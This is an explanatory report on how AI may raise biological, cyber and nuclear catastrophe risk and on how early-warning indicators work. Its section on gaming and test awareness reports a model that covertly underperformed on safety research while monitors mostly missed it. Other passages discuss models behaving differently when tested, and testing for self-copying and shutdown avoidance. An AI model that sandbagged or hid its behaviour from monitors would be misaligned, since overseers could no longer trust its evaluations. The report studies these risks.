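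| 10 people (2025) | Laboratory | Results favoured AI, but too few people to tell |
| 57 novices (2026) | Computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 153 novices (2026) | Laboratory | No significant effect on the main outcome |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI helps far more with analysis on a computer than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A trial of novices could therefore miss the people whom AI helps most.

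A novice's lack of manual skill will also offer less protection if robots can do more of the delicate laboratory work. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with software skills, leading AI agents already match or exceed human experts. An OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a robot in a real laboratory followed to assemble DNA successfully.

Company tests are often too small to be conclusive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without any laboratory work. The company compared its own model, Beam, with another called Kimi K3, and concluded that neither gives novices material help. But Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Such a trial could miss a real effect.

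### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Researchers have to rely on forecasts to estimate AI's effect on actual epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The two groups gave similar answers. The table shows the experts' medians, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them.

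| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and stop users from bypassing the safety rules, and that the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts think these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points) if they worked as intended. They would do less if an equally capable model were free to download, or if some DNA suppliers ignored the rules.

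AI met the assumption in the second row almost at once. Most participants had expected it to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a risk of 1.5%. Yet Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters some months later for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups may simply have held different views, or people may attach less importance to a test score once AI has achieved it.

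Parry and colleagues also asked the 77 to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The 77 overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated AI.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Participants in one study underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, and those in the other overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Both errors are reasons to be cautious about forecasts that use AI test scores to estimate the risk of an epidemic.

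After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. They didn't expect that soon, and their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

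*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a separate model and gives higher figures for lone attackers. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

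That would be a disaster, but a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, more than 500 times as many. The other forecasts use an even lower threshold of 100,000 deaths. These studies show how AI might make deliberate or accidental epidemics more common, but they can't show how often an epidemic would kill a tenth of humanity.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

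During 2026, Anthropic treated several models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It found it "much less clear" that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 than it had been for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic had updated its threshold for novel weapons by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so judgements from different months may not be strictly comparable.

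The CB-1 judgements don't contradict Hong and colleagues' trial, which tested older models. A company may also treat a model as dangerous before anyone has proved that it is.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a test in which participants used the model on difficult research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. On the virus problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

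Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would cross the threshold. After the company has tested and released a model, someone might also find a way around its remaining weaknesses that a test of the model alone would not show, perhaps by combining it with other software or with an expert who supplies the judgement it lacks.

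MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that the decision depended mostly on tests with human participants. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 in May 2026. Tests with human participants can reveal poor judgement that a quiz would miss, but they are slow and usually involve few people, so a company can't easily repeat them every time a model changes.

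CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with its models could have supported weapons development. The case suggests that safeguards should address trained scientists as well as novices, though it doesn't establish how much the models helped.

AI can also strengthen defences against disease. The skills that *ABC-Bench* tests could speed up medical research as well as misuse. Anthropic tries to separate the two uses by limiting access. Its public model, Fable 5.2, has strong biology safeguards, while vetted biomedical researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured several layers of protection, including model safeguards and DNA order screening, because no single layer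 is reliable. The trials above measured how much AI helps people trying to make viruses, so we can't tell from them whether it helps defenders more.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence that AI can help attackers in practice is stronger for computer networks than for biology. In October 2026, researchers revealed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites. The flaws were more than a decade old, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2024, researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a team at Calif used AI to help develop working attacks.

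PHP's developers released fixes on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17 and that "mass activity" began soon after the fixes. By October 30, Whittaker was reporting that the wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". These accounts are compatible, because attackers can probe many servers without taking over many of them. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) confirms that some attackers were using the flaws, but by late October nobody had reported the feared mass break-ins.

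The same case is the best evidence for AI's value in defence. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The defenders' lead was also short, because attacks began before the fixes were ready. Even so, they repaired a flaw that might otherwise have stayed in the code for years. A fix protects only the servers that install it, and many were running outdated versions of PHP.

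One case can't show how much AI adds to cyber risk in general. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate this for nine types of attack, from phishing emails to the disruption of infrastructure. For each type, they multiplied four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

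If AI raised each of the four quantities by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴). The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. An attack with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds 11% of the time. Raising each step's chance to 90% would raise that to 35%. But if one step had only a 1% chance, the attack's chance of success could not exceed 1%, however much AI helped with the other nine. AI may therefore seem to add little until it can do the hardest step, after which the risk could rise quickly.

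Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage without AI, then asked how AI with a given score on two tests of hacking skill would change each quantity in the estimate. In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 increased expected damage, with the largest increase for phishing. In the other two, which covered espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, it appeared to reduce damage. They suggest that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but also found that inconsistent estimates of uncertainty could account for part of the reduction.

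They call the numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on just one type of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. The estimates for other attacks came from AI models playing the part of experts. Where the two could be compared, the humans expected a much larger increase in damage than the models did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The estimates are also out of date. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the earlier Opus 4.8 on tests of developing attacks, though it saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

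### Why cyberattacks are more likely to set off other disasters

Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars, which suits most cyberattacks. To kill 800 million people, an attack would have to stop food, water or power from reaching much of the world for a long time. Even a flaw shared by most websites would not in itself cut off anyone's water. Computer systems also differ between countries and companies, and operators can often disconnect them, restore backups or run equipment by hand.

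A cyberattack could still start a disaster in which most of the deaths come from hunger, disease or war. It could cause the kind of long power failure that Denkenberger and colleagues want people to prepare for, expose dangerous research, or make a government think an enemy is about to attack.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that researchers have underestimated how catastrophic military AI systems built to attack networks could be. The argument is plausible because repairs are much harder if an attacker can adapt to them, and an agent that spread without human direction might hit many countries at once. But the argument is about what such systems could do. The PHP case shows that AI can help people find a widespread flaw, which is far less than causing prolonged blackouts across several continents.

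### Nuclear weapons

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes six hypothetical scenarios in which AI makes nuclear escalation more likely. They include AI used within nuclear command systems, in the forces around those systems, and by an enemy against them. Most of the concern is about shorter decision times, false alarms, doubts about whether a country could retaliate, and disinformation.

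Several countries already use AI to support battlefield decisions, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*. If AI lets one side choose and strike targets faster, the other has less time to work out what is happening. Its leaders may respond by giving commanders more freedom to act, or by relying on AI themselves. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, considers the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk. But the claim that faster conventional warfare could lead to nuclear war is an inference, since no war has tested it.

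Nuclear warning systems gave false alarms long before modern AI. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. This is good evidence that warning systems can fail and that human doubt can help, but it doesn't establish whether AI would make such failures more or less common.

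Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI cut false alarms by a factor of ten, about 9% of alarms would be real, and the officers on duty might trust the system far more than they should.

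Requiring a second, independent system to agree would help much more. If it were as accurate as the first, about 91% of the alarms they agreed on would be real. But if both relied on the same AI model or the same data, they could make the same mistake, and most of this protection would disappear.

AI could also weaken a country's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Countries hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once. AI might find them by combining satellite images, sonar and other data. If an enemy had a 50% chance of finding each of ten hidden launchers independently, at least one would survive 99.9% of the time. If the chance were 95%, at least one would survive only 40% of the time. So retaliation stays likely until detection is nearly perfect, unless a single discovery exposes every launcher. Even then, a government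 that wrongly believed its weapons were exposed might put them on higher alert, which could be dangerous.

Disinformation could come from people outside both governments. A terrorist group might forge a video of a leader announcing an attack to try to start a war between two countries. AI makes convincing forgeries easy to make, but any estimate of how a government would respond to one in a nuclear crisis rests on judgement. Military commanders have other sources of information, though they may have only minutes to check them.

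The case for defensive uses of AI is equally speculative. AI could spot faulty sensors, compare warnings from different sources, and help inspectors verify arms agreements. Faster analysis could also give leaders time to check the results, but they might act sooner instead. Which they do depends more on military procedures and training than on the AI's accuracy.

### How the evidence compares

| Danger | Measured or observed | Forecast or modelled | Still mostly argument |
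|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Large gains on computer tasks, no significant gain in the main laboratory trial | Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic rises from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | Whether AI could help make a pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity |
| Cyber | Researchers used AI to develop working attacks on PHP | More expected damage in seven of nine types of attack | Whether an attack could disable infrastructure worldwide for months |
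| Nuclear | Armed forces already use AI to support battlefield decisions | No comparable estimate of AI's effect | Whether AI would change a leader's decision to launch |

Biology has the best experiments, but they are quickly becoming outdated. Cyber risk has the clearest real-world evidence, though most of the harm so far has been financial. The evidence is weakest for nuclear weapons, and it may remain so because nobody can run a randomised trial of real nuclear crises. Weak evidence is a poor reason to rank nuclear danger last, since even a small rise in the chance of nuclear war could add millions of expected deaths.

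The evidence that AI helps defence is similarly uneven. Researchers have used AI to find real software flaws in time for developers to fix them. The evidence that biological safeguards help so far consists mostly of forecasts, and the idea that AI could make nuclear crises safer still needs testing in realistic exercises.

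## What makes an indicator useful as early warning?

An OpenAI model matched leading virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2025. The result came early, but a laboratory trial that summer left it unclear how much danger the score indicated.

An indicator is a quantity or event that people can observe now and that changes the estimated chance of a later catastrophe. To be useful as early warning, it has to meet four conditions:

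1. It changes before the harm happens.
2. It is much more common when a catastrophe is coming than when the world is safe.
3. People can measure it honestly, even if someone would gain from a false reading.
4. It leaves enough time for a response.

An indicator can meet the first condition and still fail the last. Suppose an unusual virus appears in sewage 40 days before hospitals fill up. If laboratories need 10 days to confirm the finding and factories need another 100 days to make a vaccine, the vaccine will be ready 70 days after the hospitals fill up, though the warning still comes early enough to close borders.

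Leading indicators change before the harm happens, while lagging indicators record harm that has already happened. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on which harm it is meant to warn about. A thousand deaths from a pathogen designed with AI would be a lagging indicator of that attack but a leading indicator of a larger one.

Indicators also differ in what they measure.

| Type | Example | Main weakness |
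|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system's score on a test of virology or hacking | The skill may not carry over to a real attack |
| Intent | An AI system deceives its developers, or a terrorist group recruits biologists | Easy to hide |
| Access | Number of power stations that let AI systems issue commands | Many separate owners have to report it |
| Vulnerability | Share of servers running outdated software | Doesn't show whether anyone will attack |
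| Harm | Deaths, or money lost to cybercrime | Arrives late |

Indicators of capability usually give the earliest warning, and indicators of harm are usually the most convincing. Most published measurements are of capability, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes as a source of risk, not a measure of it. A capability score doesn't show who would attack, which target they would choose or how the harm would follow.

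### Why most alarms are false

As with warnings of nuclear attack, most alarms about any rare catastrophe are false, even if the indicator is good. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. An indicator raises an alarm in 90% of the years that lead to a catastrophe and in 5% of the years that don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a catastrophe after an alarm is

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%.

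In 100,000 such years, 100 would lead to a catastrophe, and the indicator would raise an alarm in 90 of them. It would also raise an alarm in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe years, so only 90 of the 5,085 alarms would precede a catastrophe.

The alarm is still very informative, because it raises the estimated chance of a catastrophe 18-fold. A year without an alarm lowers the estimate to about a tenth of its starting value. The table shows how a better indicator would change these results.

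| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of catastrophe after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 5% | 1.9% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 1% | 8.3% | 0.01% |

Better detection makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring but hardly changes how likely a catastrophe is after an alarm. Designers can make alarms more believable by reducing false ones or by requiring two independent indicators to agree. If both indicators were like the one in the first row, the chance of a catastrophe after both raised an alarm would be about 24%.

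### When to act on an alarm that is probably false

A response is worth its cost when the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of acting:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

An indicator can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, because an alarm can still change a decision. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on emergency measures that would prevent a $2 trillion loss. The loss is 200 times the cost, so the measures are worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1/200, or 0.5%. After an alarm, the probability is 1.8% and the expected loss is about $35 billion, so the government should act even though the alarm is 98% likely to be false. Without an alarm, the expected loss is only $2 billion, and the measures aren't worth buying.

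This assumes that the response would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the threshold rises to 1%, which the alarm still meets. If it would prevent only a quarter, the threshold rises to 2%, which the alarm does not meet, and the government should not fund the response.

Over the long run, such a government would respond about once every 20 years, and 56 or 57 times for every real catastrophe. Those responses would cost about $565 billion and prevent a $2 trillion loss, so in theory they would be worth the money. But officials who had seen five or six expensive false alarms in a row might ignore the next alarm. Starting with cheaper steps, such as checking the reading or preparing supplies, makes it easier to keep responding.

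*Big bang, low bar* makes a related argument about AI, criticising the journal *Nature* for dismissing scientists' concerns about AI catastrophe as "fearmongering narratives". The essay takes no side on whether the scientists are right, but argues that the bar for taking such a danger seriously should be low and that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss it so confidently. This is convincing for research and monitoring, which cost little compared with the possible loss. The same evidence wouldn't necessarily justify stopping AI development, which would cost far more.

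The rule can also go wrong when the stakes are enormous. If a catastrophe would destroy 10¹⁶ future lives, almost any probability meets the threshold. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* calls this problem "Pascal's mugging", where we would have to act on many far-fetched hypotheses because their stakes are huge. It argues that before we let large stakes sway us, we need to establish a trustworthy lower bound on the probability and search for other hypotheses that would deserve as much attention.

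The 1.8% figure passes that test only if its inputs are sound. The alarm meets the 0.5% threshold as long as the false-alarm rate is below about 18%. Nobody has measured that rate for AI catastrophes, and nobody can measure a detection rate for an event that has never happened. If governments respond to an alarm and no disaster follows, they may not know whether the alarm was false or the response worked.

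### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

Without a record of past AI catastrophes, researchers can ask experts which events would change their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this approach between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would raise or lower that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows the probability of extinction for each combination of events happening or not happening.

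The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a small set for closer study, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of those questions.

To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used a measure called value of information, which is the average amount that learning the answer would change a person's forecast. Suppose someone now puts the chance of extinction at *p*, and an answer would move it to *q*. The size of that change is

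*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of information is the average of *D* over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. An event that would be alarming but almost certainly won't happen scores low, and so does a likely event that would change nothing. The researchers then divided the result by the highest possible score, that of a question that would reveal for certain whether AI causes extinction.

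One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. They saw only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would soon cut many people off from money, voting or travel, but would raise their extinction estimate to 10% if that happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. The value of information is then about 0.002, out of a maximum of 0.0079, so learning whether it happens would remove about 25% of the forecaster's uncertainty.

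The table shows the five highest-scoring questions from the interviews and two popular ones from forecasting websites, as the superforecasters rated them.

| Event | Origin | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and experts find the global response ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
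| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at low cost | Interviews | 1.37% |
| By 2030, AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | Websites | 0.27% |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence | Websites | 0.14% |

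Among questions with answers due by 2030, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If there were no real difference between the two groups, a gap that large would appear about 2.5% of the time. For 2050–2070 the ratio was eleven, but was not statistically significant.

The ninefold result comes from very few people, and single opinions had a large effect. The superforecaster in the example above accounts for most of the 3.55% in the second row, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. No difference between any two individual questions was statistically significant. The comparison also favours the interviews, since users of forecasting websites often choose questions because they are interesting, rather than because the answers would help predict something else.

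A separate group of concerned experts, who on average put the chance of extinction at 17%, would learn most from whether anyone had built an aligned artificial general intelligence (one that reliably does what people want) by 2070. The answer would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty, but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. The experts' questions due in 2050–2070 would remove 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. The most informative answers may therefore come too late to serve as early warning.

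The study also looked for signs of extinction, some of which would be useless for preventing smaller catastrophes. By the time AI had killed a million people, what many analysts call a catastrophe would already have happened. People who want to prevent such disasters need indicators from earlier in the chain of causes.

Several indicators together are more informative than one. Seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four of the events: a million deaths, people cut off from money and voting, a power-seeking system, and feasible extinction-level pathogens. Their average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

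McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments may pay too much attention to AI capabilities and investment, and too little to alignment and actual harm. This conclusion is tentative because their sample was small. Forecasters also found conditional questions hard, and some at first gave contradictory answers.

### Why sceptical and concerned forecasters stayed apart

An indicator that changed the minds of both sides in the debate over AI risk would be especially valuable. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that scientists have promoted adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together on a dispute, as a remedy for unresolved contradictory claims. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used this method with concerned and sceptical forecasters to look for such indicators.

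Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the 11 sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the 11 concerned participants a median of 31. The participants read background material, debated online and had regular video calls with someone from the other side. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for near-term questions. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 questions and spent longer forecasting four.

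The question expected to most reduce the disagreement between the two groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the forecasts of a sceptic and a concerned participant whose disagreement was typical.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
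|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If testers found the abilities, the gap between these two people would widen, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. The gap narrows on average because both think testers probably won't find the abilities, and that result would reassure the concerned participant. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

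The median sceptic would react more strongly than this one, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding. But they thought that finding only 1% likely, while the median concerned participant thought it 25% likely.

Some popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group. These included faster US economic growth, a partisan split over AI, and a law requiring tests before release. Each side cared more about whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned participants' median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

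Events too unlikely to score well on value of information can still be important warnings. The sceptics gave only about a 0.25% chance that AI would cause two separate disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. If that happened, their estimate of existential risk would rise to 1.3%. A declared war between major powers would raise the concerned group's estimate to 40%. A monitoring scheme should therefore include some alarming events that most people don't expect.

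Near-term questions have a small effect partly because no single question is likely to settle most of the dispute. If one could, the Forecasting Research Institute points out, the two sides would probably disagree less already. People also interpret the same event differently. When asked about an AI system that resists shutdown, a concerned person may imagine one that defies governments, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically counts. Precise criteria reduce this problem, but both sides still have to decide what the event implies about the next 70 years.

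### Indicators at each step of a causal model

Causal risk models are another way to choose indicators. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as laying out the steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Each step that has to happen before the harm could be measured as an indicator.

Engineers have long used this method. In nuclear power, analysts work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core and estimate the chance of each, which shows where safety measures would help most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. It recommends broad ranges, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000", over precise probabilities because there is little or no historical data on AI catastrophes.

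A simple model of a pandemic attack shows how this works. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to start a pandemic, and their chances of passing each step are as follows.

| Step | Chance of success | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Make a workable plan | 10% | AI scores on planning and troubleshooting tests |
| Obtain the DNA | 5% | Share of DNA suppliers that don't screen orders |
| Make the virus | 2% | Novices' success in laboratory trials |
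| Release it and start a pandemic | 10% | Time health agencies take to detect a new disease |

Multiplying the first number by the four chances gives 0.01 pandemics a year, or one a century. AI could make planning at most ten times as likely to succeed, by raising its chance of success from 10% to 100%, and laboratory work up to fifty times as likely. In this example, a laboratory trial can therefore detect a larger possible change in risk than a written test can, but it is slower and more expensive.

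The model can also help people choose a response to a bad reading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses such pathways to identify measures suited to each scenario. For example, if novices began to succeed in the laboratory, governments could tighten screening of DNA orders while researchers worked on the other steps.

Multiplying the average chances of each step can give a misleading estimate if the steps aren't independent. Someone skilled enough to make a virus is probably also better at obtaining DNA, so the estimate would be too low. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on AI risk tends to neglect such links. A model can also leave out whole paths. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that, unlike a valve or a pump, an AI system can find new ways to cause a failure. Indicators based on known paths should therefore be combined with some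 broader signs of trouble, such as unexplained deaths or large unauthorised uses of computing power.

### Indicators borrowed from ecology

Ecologists can often predict whether a population will grow by comparing how fast it adds members with how fast it loses them, without knowing why each animal behaves as it does. Geist, Meyer and colleagues, including researchers at RAND, apply this approach to AI in *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026). They derive three risk indicators from ecological models of populations and ecosystems, and present them as illustrations of a method. Whether the indicators give useful warnings depends on how well the models describe real AI systems.

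*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of a threshold. It models a population of AI agents that gains resources through successful cyberattacks and loses members to defenders. If the agents work alone, the population grows only when each agent's capability is above a certain level. If they collaborate, there is also a critical population size, above which the population grows even though no individual agent has become more capable.

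As a simplified example, suppose defenders remove 10% of the agents every month, and each agent's monthly chance of adding another is 1% for every 100 agents in the population.

| Agents | Added in a month | Removed in a month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 50 | Shrinks |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | Stays the same |
| 2,000 | 400 | 200 | Grows |

With a critical size of 1,000, tests of one agent, or even of 500 together, would not show directly that 2,000 could spread out of control. *Ecology of AI Agents* therefore proposes "population pacing", or gradually deploying larger groups while testing how their capability grows and estimating the critical size. The useful indicator would be how close the real population is to that size.

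This would be easier inside one company than on the open internet, where nobody could reliably count hostile agents. The critical size would also shift as defences changed. In the simplified version, if defenders removed only 5% of agents a month, the critical size would fall to 500.

### Gaming, test awareness and sudden jumps

People may game an indicator once it affects their money or freedom. If a company had to delay a model that passed a biology test, it could train the model to fail that test while leaving other dangerous skills intact. If regulators punished companies with many reported incidents, some would report fewer. Secret test questions, outside testers and several different measures of the same danger make gaming harder. Indicators that would be expensive to fake, such as the electricity a data centre uses, are also useful, though they reveal less about what the AI can do.

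Another difficulty is that an AI system may behave differently when tested. Wisakanto and colleagues note that some AI systems can reason about their own situation, and that some capabilities may appear only after deployment. Touzet and colleagues add that tests in a laboratory are unlikely to show with certainty how a system will behave elsewhere. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

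Test awareness weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. In the earlier example, the indicator detected 90% of coming catastrophes. If half of the dangerous systems recognised the test and behaved well, detection would fall to 45%. After an alarm, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.9%, still above the 0.5% bar for acting. But a year without an alarm would lower the chance from 0.1% to only about 0.06%, instead of 0.01%. A company that releases a model because it passed such a test has much weaker evidence of safety than the original detection rate suggests.

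A slow trend can also give no warning of a jump. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes AI and its surroundings as complex systems, where growth can be uneven, new behaviour can emerge, and one failure can set off others. In the ecological example, a population of 900 agents shrinks while one of 1,100 grows, so a graph of past losses could look reassuring just before rapid growth begins. Wisakanto and colleagues list capability jumps among the known gaps in AI risk assessment because they have little comparable history to predict them from.

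An indicator must be measured often enough to keep pace with the change it tracks. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and testers measure it once a year, it can grow eightfold between tests. Monthly testing would limit that growth to about 19%, but a new tool or training method could still cause a larger jump the day after a test. To allow for this, developers can set the response threshold well below the level they consider dangerous, and test again whenever they change a model's training, tools or access. Both precautions cause more false alarms, which can be justified under the decision rule when the possible loss is large enough.

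## Which indicators are tracked now, and what do they show?

Researchers test what AI models can do far more often than they measure any other step between AI and a global catastrophe. A few groups also collect cases of AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. No one regularly publishes a count of the power stations, weapons and laboratories that AI systems can operate. Official statistics cover some of the harm, mainly money lost to crime, and some of what people would need after a disaster, mainly food.

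### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's skill in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.
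2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the system exploited a flaw in the scoring.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the system works alone. The system usually finishes such a task several times faster.

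GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR updated the measure in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The Information reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (cited in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

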